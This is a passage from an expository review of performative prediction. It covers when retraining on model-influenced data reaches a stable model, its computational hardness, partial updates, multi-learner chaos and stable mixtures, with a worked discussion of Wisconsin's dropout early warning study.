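The second term is lowest at the ends of the range, and the first is lowest at the end with the opposite sign to the deployed model. The best replacement is therefore −1 for any positive model and 1 for any negative model. If the institution deploys 0, both ends have a loss of −1, and 0 has the highest loss, which is 0. The set of best replacements for 0 therefore contains −1 and 1 but not 0 itself, a gap that the convexity condition in Kakutani's theorem would have ruled out.

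Allowing only a few models can also leave no stable one. Suppose that deploying a model $\theta$ produces data at $1-\theta$, and the loss is squared error. Then $\theta = \tfrac12$ is stable. But if only 0 and 1 are permitted, neither is stable, because deploying either one produces data that the other fits best.

For nonconvex losses, Anagnostides and colleagues use a weaker definition, which asks only whether small steps away from a model would lower the loss on its own data. A model $\theta^*$ is first-order stable to within $\alpha$ if

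$$\big\langle \theta-\theta^*,\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta^*)}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta^*)\big\rangle \ge -\alpha$$

for every permitted $\theta$. The left side estimates, from the slope of the loss at $\theta^*$, how much the loss would change on the way to $\theta$. If the loss is convex, a model that meets this condition is also stable to within $\alpha$ in the ordinary sense.

In the nonconvex example, 0 passes the test because the slope there is zero, although it has the highest loss on its own data. If $\varepsilon$ is below 2, the models 1 and −1 also pass, since only moving all the way to the opposite end would lower their loss. An institution that retrains a neural network by small gradient steps might stop at such a model, while full retraining would replace it. The weaker definition makes existence easier to guarantee, but a model that satisfies it may fit its own data poorly.

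### Decisions that follow a cutoff

Cutoffs are common because a forecast is a number and the decision is often yes or no. A bank grants a loan if the predicted risk is low enough, and a doctor prescribes a drug if the predicted risk is high enough. A tiny change in the forecast can therefore change the decision, and with it the person's outcome. Schools make forecasts in order to change outcomes. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a school wants high-risk students to do better than they would have done without help.

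Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, conclude that the distribution map is discontinuous whenever people act on a cutoff, and describe the usual limits on a model's influence as "patently false in practice". The first claim is too strong. A cutoff creates a jump in each person's response, but the distribution map describes the whole population. If people have different scores, a slight change in the model moves only those nearest the cutoff across it, and the data as a whole change only slightly. The distribution jumps only if many people have exactly the same score at the cutoff. This is plausible for a points system with few possible totals, and less plausible for a model that combines dozens of features.

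Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System provides a test of how large the jump is for individual students. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studies this system, which uses more than 40 features to estimate each middle school student's probability of graduating on time. The system labels students as low, moderate or high risk, and the state recommends that schools attend to the high-risk group first.

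The labels depend on a cutoff of 0.785 and a margin of error, which is about 0.03 for most students. A student is high risk if the estimate plus the margin is below the cutoff, low risk if the estimate minus the margin is above it, and moderate risk otherwise. Two students with almost identical estimates can therefore receive different labels. The study compared such students using regression discontinuity. It fitted a straight line to graduation rates on each side of the cutoff, using only students within 0.01 of it, and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The analysis covered districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

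| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 0.17 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 0.38 | 2,746 |

Neither jump is distinguishable from zero by the usual standard. If the high-risk label had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in six. The study could exclude zero for the high-risk label only by lowering the confidence level to 75%, and even then it could not exclude zero for the moderate-risk label. A second test checked whether adding the system's scores to the other features improved predictions of graduation, and it was also inconclusive.

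The evidence does not show that the label is useless, either. An effect of 4.8 points would roughly equal the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The interval includes effects more than twice that size, as well as slight harm.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms*, a later theoretical paper, Farina and Perdomo present the Wisconsin result with more confidence than the original study did. They write that the study empirically shows a "discontinuous jump" in graduation, with students above the cutoff much less likely to graduate than those below it. The estimates point in that direction, but the study, which Perdomo co-authored, could not rule out that the labels have no effect. In the later paper on model deployments, Farina and Perdomo also cite studies of medicine and online search, so their general point about cutoffs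 does not depend only on the Wisconsin study.

A weak effect would not be surprising, because the label was a recommendation and schools decided how to respond to it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores while the system was in use, from 2012 to 2023, and nobody systematically recorded what help students received.

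Even a clear jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would not imply that a small change in scores could make Wisconsin's data as a whole jump. If the 1,888 students near the high-risk cutoff had evenly spread scores, moving every score by 0.001 would change the labels of about 94 of them. If the estimated effect is correct, the number of graduates would then change by four or five, in a dataset of roughly 215,000.

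A retraining cycle would also have been hard to observe in this system. The state trained new models every year, but only on students who had had time to finish school. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. A label therefore took at least five years to affect the training data, and the system closed before it could complete more than about two rounds of feedback.

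### Finding a stable model when one exists

With one parameter and a continuous reaction, an institution can find a stable model no matter how strong the feedback is. It deploys the model in the middle of the range and retrains. If the new model is higher, a stable model lies in the upper half, and if it is lower, one lies in the lower half. The institution then repeats the test in that half, and ten deployments narrow the search to less than a thousandth of the range. In the school with one shared cutoff, this search would approach 0.5, but the retrained forecast would always differ from the deployed one by at least 0.5. The school would learn that the reaction has a jump there, or a slope too steep to distinguish from a jump.

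With many parameters, "higher" and "lower" no longer divide the range into two parts, so halving it fails. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the general problem is then PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find.

A maze of one-way passages illustrates the difficulty. Each room has at most one entrance and at most one exit, and the search begins in a room with an exit but no entrance. Following the passages must lead to a dead end, because the maze is finite and returning to an earlier room would require an extra entrance. However, a short set of rules can describe a maze with more rooms than anyone could visit, and nobody knows a shortcut to the dead end that works for all such mazes.

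An efficient method for a PPAD-hard problem would also give an efficient way to solve every problem in PPAD, including finding Nash equilibria. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

#### How a retraining problem can encode a game

In their proof, Anagnostides and colleagues build retraining problems whose stable models are solutions to another problem already known to be PPAD-hard. The loss is half the squared distance between the model and the data, $\tfrac12\lVert\theta-z\rVert^2$, and all the data lie at one point, $z = g(\theta)$. For this loss $\beta = \gamma = 1$, so the feedback ratio is the sensitivity of $g$.

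The hard problem is a variational inequality. It starts from a map $F$ that assigns an arrow to every point in the permitted range, and asks for a point $\theta^*$ such that

$$\langle \theta-\theta^*, F(\theta^*)\rangle \ge 0 \quad\text{for every permitted } \theta.$$

A solution is a point where a ball pushed in the direction $-F$ would stay put, either because the push is zero or because it presses the ball against the edge of the range. Some games have this form. Each coordinate is one player's probability of choosing an action, and the push changes it in whichever direction that player would gain. The solutions are then Nash equilibria.

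To turn this into a retraining problem, let the data respond according to

$$g(\theta) = \theta - F(\theta).$$

The gradient of the loss at the deployed model, computed on the data that model induces, is $\theta - g(\theta) = F(\theta)$. A model is therefore stable exactly when $g(\theta) = \theta$, so finding a stable model would also solve the game.

Finding a stable model can be hard even when the feedback is only slightly stronger than the convergence guarantee allows. Multiplying all the arrows $F(\theta)$ by $\lambda < 1$ leaves the resting places unchanged, and if the original arrows change no faster than the position does, the sensitivity of $g(\theta) = \theta - \lambda F(\theta)$ is at most $1+\lambda$. However, an error of $\alpha$ in the scaled problem corresponds to a larger error of $\alpha/\lambda$ in the original. Since the original is hard to solve even to within about 0.0147,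 finding a model that is stable to within $\alpha$ is hard even when the feedback ratio is limited to about $1+68\alpha$, which is 1.068 for $\alpha = 0.001$.

The problem remains hard even if $g$ is affine (a constant plus a linear function), because each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. In a stable model, some parameters may be at 0, some at 1, and the rest in between. If the institution knew which were which, it would only need to solve linear equations, which is easy. But 20 parameters allow about 3.5 billion combinations, and 100 allow about $5\times10^{47}$. Some methods avoid trying every combination in many cases, but no known method does so in every case.

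#### Searching by deployment

The discussion so far assumes that the institution knows exactly how the data react and lacks only computing time. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if it has to learn the reaction by deploying models, the number of times it must deploy and retrain can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, even if $\rho$ is only slightly above 1 and the required accuracy is fixed. This lower bound does not depend on any assumption about PPAD.

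The bound comes from a 1989 theorem by Hirsch and colleagues about searching for a fixed point of an unknown map $T$. The data respond according to $g(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\theta + \lambda T(\theta)$, so each deployment reveals the value of $T$ at one point. An adversary can design $T$ so that its values at the points tested so far reveal little about where the fixed point is. The bound applies to repeated retraining and to any more sophisticated method that chooses its next model from the results of earlier ones. Examining the data more closely would not help, because in this construction every data point equals the retrained model's parameters.

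#### The narrow band above 1

Efficient methods can still find an approximately stable model when $\rho$ is slightly above 1, for example by adding a small penalty to the loss. Suppose the feedback ratio in the squared-distance problem is $1+\delta$. If the institution adds $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, with $\mu$ slightly larger than $\delta$, the ratio falls below 1 and retraining converges to a model that is stable for the penalized loss. For the original loss, that model is stable to within about $\mu$ times the squared width of the parameter range.

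The institution can use this penalty if $\delta$ is much smaller than the error it can accept. If $\delta$ is larger, a penalty strong enough to make retraining converge may make the error too large. More refined methods give the limits below, where the required accuracy $\alpha$ determines how far above 1 the feedback ratio can be.

| Feedback ratio $\rho$ | Finding a model stable to within $\alpha$ |
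|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining converges, but slowly if $\rho$ is close to 1 |
| Up to 1 plus a multiple of $\alpha^4$ | Computing time grows polynomially with the number of parameters and with $\log(1/\alpha)$ |
| Up to 1 plus a small multiple of $\alpha$ | Computing time grows polynomially with $1/\alpha$ |
| Up to about $1+68\alpha$ | PPAD-hard in the worst case |

The second row is a result of Anagnostides and colleagues, who also derive the third from a 2025 result by Diakonikolas. The number that multiplies $\alpha$ in the third row shrinks as the parameter range widens. The third and fourth rows differ only in this number, so there is little room for better algorithms. For an accuracy of 0.01, $\alpha^4$ is one hundred-millionth, so the fastest guarantee barely extends beyond 1.

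### Hard problems and typical ones

PPAD-hardness means that no efficient method is likely to work on every problem with a feedback ratio above 1, but many individual problems may be easy. For example, the halving method finds the stable forecast on its first try for the teachers with slightly different cutoffs, even though they produce a feedback ratio of 100. In the simulated credit market, plain retraining reached a stable model at a sensitivity hundreds of times above the guaranteed range.

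The hard problems also have an artificial structure, in which the data for each parameter depend on the other parameters in a pattern arranged to encode a game. Loan applicants who adjust their records to look safer have no reason to produce such a pattern. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that finding a stable model may be easier in standard strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better decision, but they leave the question open. They do prove hardness for a version in which the institution also influences the cost of manipulation, for example through audits and penalties.

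Finding a stable model is hard even at a fixed, fairly coarse accuracy if the feedback is strong enough and each parameter has its own upper and lower limit. For other shapes of parameter range, such as a ball, the hardness proof covers only exponentially small errors. A lender that retrains on a sample of its customers could not measure stability that precisely, so this part of the result matters little for its choice of model.

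Finding the optimal model instead of a stable one can also be computationally hard. In strategic classification, finding the optimal classifier is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for thousands of other problems that have no known ones. Anagnostides and colleagues show that even a local optimum, a classifier that can't be improved by changing a single label, can be hard to find.

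## Slower updates, past data and several learners

An institution caught in a retraining cycle can move its model only part of the way to the retrained one, or train on data from several past deployments. Both work when retraining overshoots the stable model, but not when retraining keeps moving the model away from it in the same direction. Overshooting becomes more likely when several institutions predict the same outcome, and less likely when people adapt gradually.

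### Moving part of the way

In the linear model, where retraining after the deployment of $\theta$ gives $a + b\theta$, suppose the institution moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way there:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta\,(a + b\,\theta_t).$$

Each round now multiplies the distance from the stable model by $1-\eta(1-b)$ instead of $b$. The distance shrinks to zero exactly when this factor lies between −1 and 1. For positive $\eta$, that means $b < 1$ and $\eta < 2/(1-b)$.

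When $b = -1.5$, full retraining produces growing swings, but updates with any $\eta$ below 0.8 converge to the stable model. Moving halfway to the retrained model multiplies the signed distance from the stable model by −0.25, and moving 40% of the way reaches the stable model in one step.

With $b = 1.5$, the multiplier is $1 + 0.5\eta$, which exceeds 1 for every positive $\eta$. Smaller steps slow the divergence, to 5% a round if $\eta = 0.1$, but cannot stop it, because each step moves the model away from the stable one. For example, if $a = 1$ and the current model is 0, retraining gives 1, but the stable model is −2. The feedback ratio is 1.5 in both examples, so it cannot be used to predict whether smaller steps will help.

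In the school example with one shared cutoff, a constant $\eta$ replaces the alternation between 0 and 1 with a smaller two-cycle, between $(1-\eta)/(2-\eta)$ and $1/(2-\eta)$. For $\eta = 0.1$ these are 0.474 and 0.526. The forecast never settles, because there is no stable value between these two. The school's loss falls from 1 to 0.277, close to the lowest possible value of 0.25. The students do not benefit, since every second group still drops out. If the school lets $\eta$ shrink towards zero over time, the forecast approaches one half, which is optimal but still not stable.

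### Gradient steps

Retraining in full every round can be expensive. Repeated gradient descent is cheaper: the institution computes the slope of the loss at the current model, on the data that model produced, and takes one step of size $h$ downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - h\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta_t).$$

In the linear model, a gradient step of size $h$ moves the institution a fraction $2h$ of the way to the retrained model. With other losses, a gradient step and a partial move can lead to different outcomes. One example is the loss $\beta y\theta$ with data at $y = \varepsilon\theta$, which made full retraining jump between 1 and −1 even under the weakest reaction. Moving a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the retrained model still leaves a two-cycle, between $\eta/(2-\eta)$ and its negative, because the retrained model is always at one end of the range.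 A gradient step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-h\beta\varepsilon$, so a small enough $h$ leads to the stable model at 0. The steps get shorter near 0 because the gradient gets smaller.

If the data in this example were at $-\varepsilon\theta$ instead, the multiplier would be $1+h\beta\varepsilon$, and gradient steps of any size would move $\theta$ away from 0.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated gradient descent converges to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, the step size is at most $2/(\beta+\gamma)$, and

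$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{(\beta+\gamma)(1+1.5\,h\beta)}.$$

For the linear model, where $\beta = \gamma = 2$, this requires a sensitivity below one half, although small gradient steps work for every $b$ below 1. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, extended the guarantee to every $\varepsilon$ below $\gamma/\beta$, the same threshold as for full retraining, provided the stable model is not at the edge of the permitted range. They also proved that beyond this threshold gradient descent can fail whatever the step sizes. This result describes the worst case, and small steps still solve many problems beyond the threshold, including the linear model with $b = -1.5$.

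Where full retraining already works, small steps can be much slower. For a sensitivity of 0.5 in the linear model, the step size in their theorem guarantees only that the distance to the stable point shrinks by 5% a round. Removing 99% of that distance could then take 90 rounds, compared with seven under full retraining.

### How often to deploy

An institution can estimate the slope for a gradient step from a single new record, update the model, and then decide whether to release it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two release policies. Under **greedy deployment**, the institution releases the model after every update, as a navigation service would if it revised its travel time forecast after each trip. Under **lazy deployment**, it makes many updates on data collected under the same deployed model before releasing the result. Greedy deployment resembles repeated gradient descent with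 noise, while lazy deployment is closer to full retraining.

Both policies converge under much the same conditions as full retraining. With greedy deployment, the error after $k$ releases falls in proportion to $1/k$, the same rate as for data that do not react. With lazy deployment, the institution can make the error fall like $1/k^q$ for any power $q$ it chooses, if it collects on the order of $k^{1.1q}$ records between releases $k$ and $k+1$. Leaving constants aside, cutting the error to a hundredth takes 100 releases and 100 records with greedy deployment, or 10 releases and nearly 600 records with lazy deployment and $q = 2$.

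Many institutions would prefer the second option. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. In experiments by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, greedy deployment generally did better when the population reacted weakly, and lazy deployment did better when it reacted strongly.

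Strong feedback against the forecast does not always rule out greedy deployment. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* analyses squared loss with one record per release, in a model where outcomes depend linearly on the features and on the deployed predictions. Without a penalty on large parameters, its bound on the step size is $2/((1-b)R^2)$, where $R$ is the greatest length of a feature vector. This is the earlier limit from the linear model, adjusted for the length of the feature vectors. With a constant step size, noise in single records leaves some error, but this error disappears if the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

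### Reactions to predictions instead of parameters

Neural networks fall outside these guarantees because their loss is generally not convex in the parameters. Parameters are also an odd measure of how much a network has changed. Swapping two of its internal units, together with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the predictions, so applicants who see only their credit scores would not notice the change.

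Mofakhami and colleagues therefore measure sensitivity in predictions. Let $p_f(z)$ be the probability density of a record $z$ after the institution deploys the prediction function $f$. In a later version of the condition, the sensitivity is the smallest $s$ for which

$$\int \frac{\big(p_{f'}(z)-p_f(z)\big)^2}{p_f(z)}\,dz \;\le\; s\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D(f)}\big(f(x)-f'(x)\big)^2$$

holds for every pair of functions. The left side, called the Pearson chi-squared divergence, adds up the squared changes in density, giving more weight to changes in rare records. The right side is the average squared difference in predictions, multiplied by $s$.

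The loss must now be strongly convex in the prediction, which squared error is for any network. If $\gamma$ is the constant of that convexity and $M$ is the steepest slope of the loss in the prediction, retraining converges when

$$\frac{\sqrt{s}\,M}{\gamma} < 1.$$

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) derives this form, which removes a constant from the original condition. For a nearly fair coin whose chance of heads moves by $b$ per unit change in the forecast, the ratio is close to $|b|$, much as in the linear model.

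The gain for neural networks depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The theorem assumes that the possible prediction functions form a convex set, but the average of two networks of a given size is usually not a network of that size. It also assumes that training finds the best function, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. The divergence is infinite if all the data sit at one value and that value moves, as in the linear model. It works better when people's responses are partly random. For example, in a test case that Mofakhami and colleagues designed, as described by Kehrenberg and colleagues, rejected loan applicants replace some of their features with those of randomly chosen other people.

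### Training on data from several deployments

Institutions often keep their old data, and training on it has an effect similar to taking a smaller step. In the linear model, if the institution trains on equal parts of the data from its last two deployments, retraining converges exactly when $b$ is between −2 and 1, instead of between −1 and 1. With the last $n$ datasets, the range is from $-n$ to 1. Old data therefore helps against overshooting, but if $b$ is 1 or more, no fixed weights that sum to 1 make retraining converge.

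Khorsandi and colleagues study such combinations in general. They first prove that in some problems, ordinary retraining shrinks the distance from the stable model only by the guaranteed factor $\rho$ each round, so nobody can prove a faster rate from the same assumptions. The linear model behaves this way. They then show that under their prediction-based conditions, plus a slightly stricter sensitivity requirement, averaging two datasets guarantees convergence for ratios up to $2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.155, whereas ordinary retraining may fail at ratios above 1.

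This factor does not seem to hold when the model drifts steadily in one direction. The proof relies on each update being at most $\sqrt{3}/2$ times the ratio times the longer of the previous two updates. But if those two updates had the same length and direction, the average of two datasets moves just as far as a single dataset would, and the reduction by $\sqrt{3}/2$ disappears. For the nearly fair coin with $b = 1.1$, averaging two datasets only slows the drift away from the stable model. The improvement seems more reliable for problems in which retraining overshoots.

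Khorsandi and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any weighted combination of past datasets can help. Under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, there are problems in which each round, in the long run, leaves at least a fraction $\rho/2$ of the distance to the stable point. In these problems, the parameters form a long chain, and each deployment adds information about only one more parameter. After ten rounds, no combination of the datasets contains any information about the parameters further along the chain, although their stable values are not zero. For $\rho = 0.9$, the limit would still allow an institution to remove 99% of the distance in about six rounds instead of 44, but the theorem doesn't provide a method for doing so.

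Their credit simulation combines the Kaggle dataset from the earlier experiments with the random feature swaps described above. They measured how much each model's loss changed when the population reacted to its deployment. Training on two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change in the early rounds, and some advantage remained after 50 rounds. Larger windows reduced the change further, but by less and less, while the time and memory needed per round grew in proportion to the window.

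Training on all past data can make retraining converge when it otherwise would not, but it can also slow convergence. In the linear model with equal batches, this method, known in online learning as follow-the-leader, is equivalent to taking a step of $\eta = 1/t$ in round $t$. With $b = -1.5$, it removes more than 99% of the initial distance in six rounds, whereas training on only the latest data never converges. With $b = 0.5$, it takes over 3,000 rounds to remove that much, compared with seven when training on only the latest data.

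*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* finds the same slowdown in language models trained partly on earlier models' output. If each round trains on half fresh human text and half text from the latest model, the model's distance from the distribution of human text halves each round. If the developer instead adds equal amounts of both to a pool and never discards anything, the distance falls only like $1/\sqrt{t}$. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect training, which isolates the feedback from other reasons a model might get worse.

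### Several learners and one outcome

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, consider several learners who predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting a price that their own trades affect. In the linear model, suppose the outcome is $a$ minus half the sum of all forecasts. A single learner faces $b = -0.5$, and full retraining converges. If two learners start from the same model and retrain at the same time, they face $b = -1$ and alternate forever. With three, $b$ is −1.5 and the swings grow, although no learner has more influence than before. With $n$ learners, each would have to keep $\eta$ below $2/(1+0.5n)$ for retraining to converge, a limit it can't calculate without knowing how many others there are.

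In Piliouras and Yu's model, learner $i$ predicts the outcome from several features $x$, with nonnegative weights $\theta^i$ that add up to 1. The outcome is

$$y = \Big\langle \theta^0 - \sum_i \lambda_i\theta^i,\; x\Big\rangle + \text{noise},$$

where $\theta^0$ is what the weights would be without any influence from the learners, and $\lambda_i > 0$ is the influence of learner $i$ (for a hedge fund, its capital). The sum of the $\lambda_i$ is the collective influence $\Lambda$. Each round, every learner multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta g}$, where $g$ is the slope of its loss in that weight, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

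If no feature is redundant, exactly one stable set of models exists, and it also has the lowest total loss. Piliouras and Yu prove that, for given influences and under some technical conditions, the learners converge to it when their learning rates are small enough. But if the learning rate is fixed and the collective influence $\Lambda$ grows, the system eventually becomes chaotic. They prove this for two features that are not too strongly correlated and learners with the same learning rate. Since adding learners increases $\Lambda$, no fixed learning rate is small enough for every number of learners.

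Their simulation uses independent features with variances 3 and 7. If all learners start from the same model, a single number $p$, the weight on the first feature, describes the system:

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t}{p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{u(p_t-0.7)}}, \qquad u = 20\,\eta\,(1+\Lambda).$$

The stable value is 0.7. Close to it, each round multiplies the distance by $1-0.21u$, so $1+\Lambda$ now plays the part that $1-b$ played in the linear model. For $\Lambda = 14$, the formula gives these outcomes:

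| Learning rate $\eta$ | Multiplier near 0.7 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.26 | Swings around 0.7 die out |
| 0.04 | −1.52 | Two-cycle between 0.463 and 0.937 |
| 0.05 | −2.15 | Chaos in the simulation |

Retraining stops converging to the stable model at a learning rate of about 0.032, where the multiplier passes −1. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026), which analyses trading algorithms that retrain on the markets they have influenced, cautions that such a crossing does not prove that a stable two-cycle exists. Establishing that requires further analysis or a direct check. Here, applying the formula repeatedly confirms the two-cycle at a rate of 0.04. At 0.05, the values are irregular, going from 0.2 to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472. Piliouras and Yu report that the irregular behaviour persists when the learners estimate the slopes from small samples,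 and that the learners' loss also fluctuates chaotically.

The theorem uses "chaos" in the formal sense of Li–Yorke chaos. The system has cycles of every length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and repeatedly separate by more than some fixed distance. Piliouras and Yu conclude that small disturbances grow exponentially and make the system unpredictable, which is a stronger claim than the definition supports. An uncountable set can also be so sparse that a randomly chosen starting point would almost never belong to it. The simulation is better evidence that ordinary starting points lead to irregular paths, though it covers only one artificial market.

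### Populations that react slowly or keep changing

The basic theory assumes that the population has finished reacting before the institution retrains. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust within hours of a new recommendation, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a lender's model works. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next distribution from the deployed model and the current distribution. A stable point is then a pair of a distribution and a model, where the distribution no longer changes under the model and no other model does better on it. They prove that retraining converges to such a pair if the transition map meets a condition similar to low sensitivity.

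A cycle can also be prevented if people adapt gradually. Suppose the data in the linear model move only a fraction $\kappa$ of the way towards $a + b\theta$ each round, and the institution retrains in full every time. The models then follow the formula for partial updates, with $\kappa$ in place of $\eta$. If $b = -1.5$ and people complete half of their adjustment each round, retraining converges. If the institution instead waited for people to finish adjusting before it retrained, the growing swings would return.

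A pure delay has the opposite effect. If everyone reacts fully, but to the previous model instead of the current one, the limit on $\eta$ below which retraining converges for $b = -1.5$ falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. Retraining would then diverge for an institution that moves 70% of the way each round, although it would converge without the delay.

The reaction may also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the distribution map drift and compares the institution's models with a changing sequence of stable or optimal models instead of a single one. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows that in the linear setting, if the feedback in every round stays below a fixed limit less than 1, the effect of the starting model fades even though the environment never settles. If the environment repeats, for example with the seasons, the models eventually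 follow a repeating path too.

Such a path can mislead an institution that tries to measure the feedback. Suppose $b = 0.5$, which is harmless, but $a$ alternates between 1 and 2 because of the season. The models then alternate between 2.67 and 3.33. If the institution estimated the feedback from two consecutive updates, a method that works when the environment is constant, it would find $b = -1$, the value that produces a permanent two-cycle. It would then adopt smaller steps to correct the feedback, although the season causes the alternation.

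## Mixtures of models that are stable when no single model is

The school with one shared cutoff has no stable forecast, so retraining with smaller steps or older data cannot find one. A mixture of forecasts can still be nearly stable, in the sense that Farina and Perdomo define in *The Stability of Online Algorithms*. If the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded and convex set, mixtures exist that are arbitrarily close to stable, however abruptly people react.

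### Comparing a mixture with one fixed rival

Let $\mu$ now stand for a mixture, that is, a probability distribution over models. The institution draws a model $\theta$ from $\mu$, deploys it and collects data from $D(\theta)$. Over many draws it builds up pooled data, in which each model's data appear in proportion to that model's probability. The **stability gap** compares two losses on these data:

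$$\mathrm{Gap}(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)\;-\;\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta').$$

The first term is the average loss of the deployed models, each on the data it produced. The second is the lowest loss that any single model $\theta'$, called the rival, could reach on the pooled data. A mixture is stable if its gap is zero or less, and stable to within $\alpha$ if its gap is at most $\alpha$. When the mixture puts all its probability on one model, this reduces to the earlier definition of a stable model.

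The definition assumes that people respond to the model the institution drew. Farina and Perdomo explain this with the Wisconsin dropout system. If the state drew its model at random, students would respond to the prediction the drawn model made about them, not to the probabilities behind the draw.

The rival has to be the same model for every draw, so it cannot give a low forecast to the groups that graduated and a high one to the groups that dropped out. The comparison also uses only data that the deployed models produced, so the gap does not measure what would happen if the institution deployed the rival.

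### Forecasts on either side of the cutoff

Suppose the school randomly draws a dropout forecast for each new group of students, either 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. If it draws 0.4, nobody gets tutoring and everyone drops out. If it draws 0.6, the school tutors the group and everyone graduates. The forecast is wrong by 0.6 in both cases, so the average squared loss is 0.36. Half the students in the pooled data drop out, so the best fixed forecast for that data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The gap is 0.11.

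For equal weight on $\tfrac12 - a$ and $\tfrac12 + a$, the same calculation gives

$$\big(\tfrac12 + a\big)^2 - \tfrac14 = a + a^2.$$

| Forecasts in use | Average loss on own data | Lowest loss of a fixed forecast on the pooled data | Stability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1, equal weight | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 and 0.6, equal weight | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.49 and 0.51, equal weight | 0.2601 | 0.25 | 0.0101 |
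| 0.5 alone | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first row shows the two forecasts that plain retraining alternates between. Using them equally often leaves a gap of 0.75, so averaging over a cycle does not by itself give stability. When the school moved only a tenth of the way each round, it reached a smaller two-cycle, between 0.474 and 0.526. The forecasts keep alternating between these values, but as a mixture they are stable to within 0.027.

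The last row shows that the school cannot replace a mixture with its mean. Forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 produce different outcomes, and no single forecast fits both. Their mean produces only one of those outcomes, and a forecast of 0 fits that outcome perfectly.

For squared loss and a single forecast, the gap splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\mu) = \mathrm{Var}(\theta) + \big(\mathbb{E}\theta - \mathbb{E}y\big)^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta, y).$$

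The variance measures how widely the forecasts are spread, and the squared difference measures how far the average forecast is from the average outcome. The covariance is negative if high forecasts tend to come with low outcomes, as in the school example, and a negative covariance widens the gap. With forecasts of 0 and 1, the variance contributes 0.25 and the covariance 0.5. Moving the forecasts closer together shrinks both contributions, and the average forecast still matches the average outcome as long as the forecasts stay on opposite sides of the cutoff.

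If outcomes follow the forecast instead, the covariance is positive and the gap can be negative. Suppose everyone drops out when the forecast is at least one half, and everyone graduates when it is lower. A mixture with equal weight on 0.1 and 0.9 then has an average loss of 0.01, while the best fixed forecast has a loss of 0.25 on the pooled data, so the gap is −0.24. The mixture counts as stable even though retraining on each forecast's own data would replace 0.1 with 0 and 0.9 with 1.

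### Why an almost stable mixture exists

No-regret algorithms, which the next section describes, already imply that such mixtures exist. In their later paper on model deployments, Farina and Perdomo give a direct proof that treats the problem as a game. The institution chooses a mixture $\mu$, and a critic chooses a rival $\theta'$. The critic's payoff is the amount by which the rival beats the deployed models on their own data:

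$$\Phi(\mu,\theta') = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta) - \ell(z;\theta')\big].$$

The stability gap of $\mu$ is the highest payoff the critic can get after seeing $\mu$. The proof therefore has to show that the institution can make this payoff zero or arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose first that the critic chooses before the institution. The institution can then deploy the critic's rival model with probability 1, which makes the payoff zero because the two models are identical. If the critic names 0.3 in the school example, the school forecasts 0.3, everyone drops out, and both forecasts have a loss of 0.49. A critic who moves first therefore cannot guarantee a payoff above zero.

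In the actual problem the critic moves second, which could be an advantage. Sion's minimax theorem, published in 1958, gives conditions under which the order makes no difference:

$$\inf_{\mu}\,\sup_{\theta'}\,\Phi(\mu,\theta') = \sup_{\theta'}\,\inf_{\mu}\,\Phi(\mu,\theta').$$

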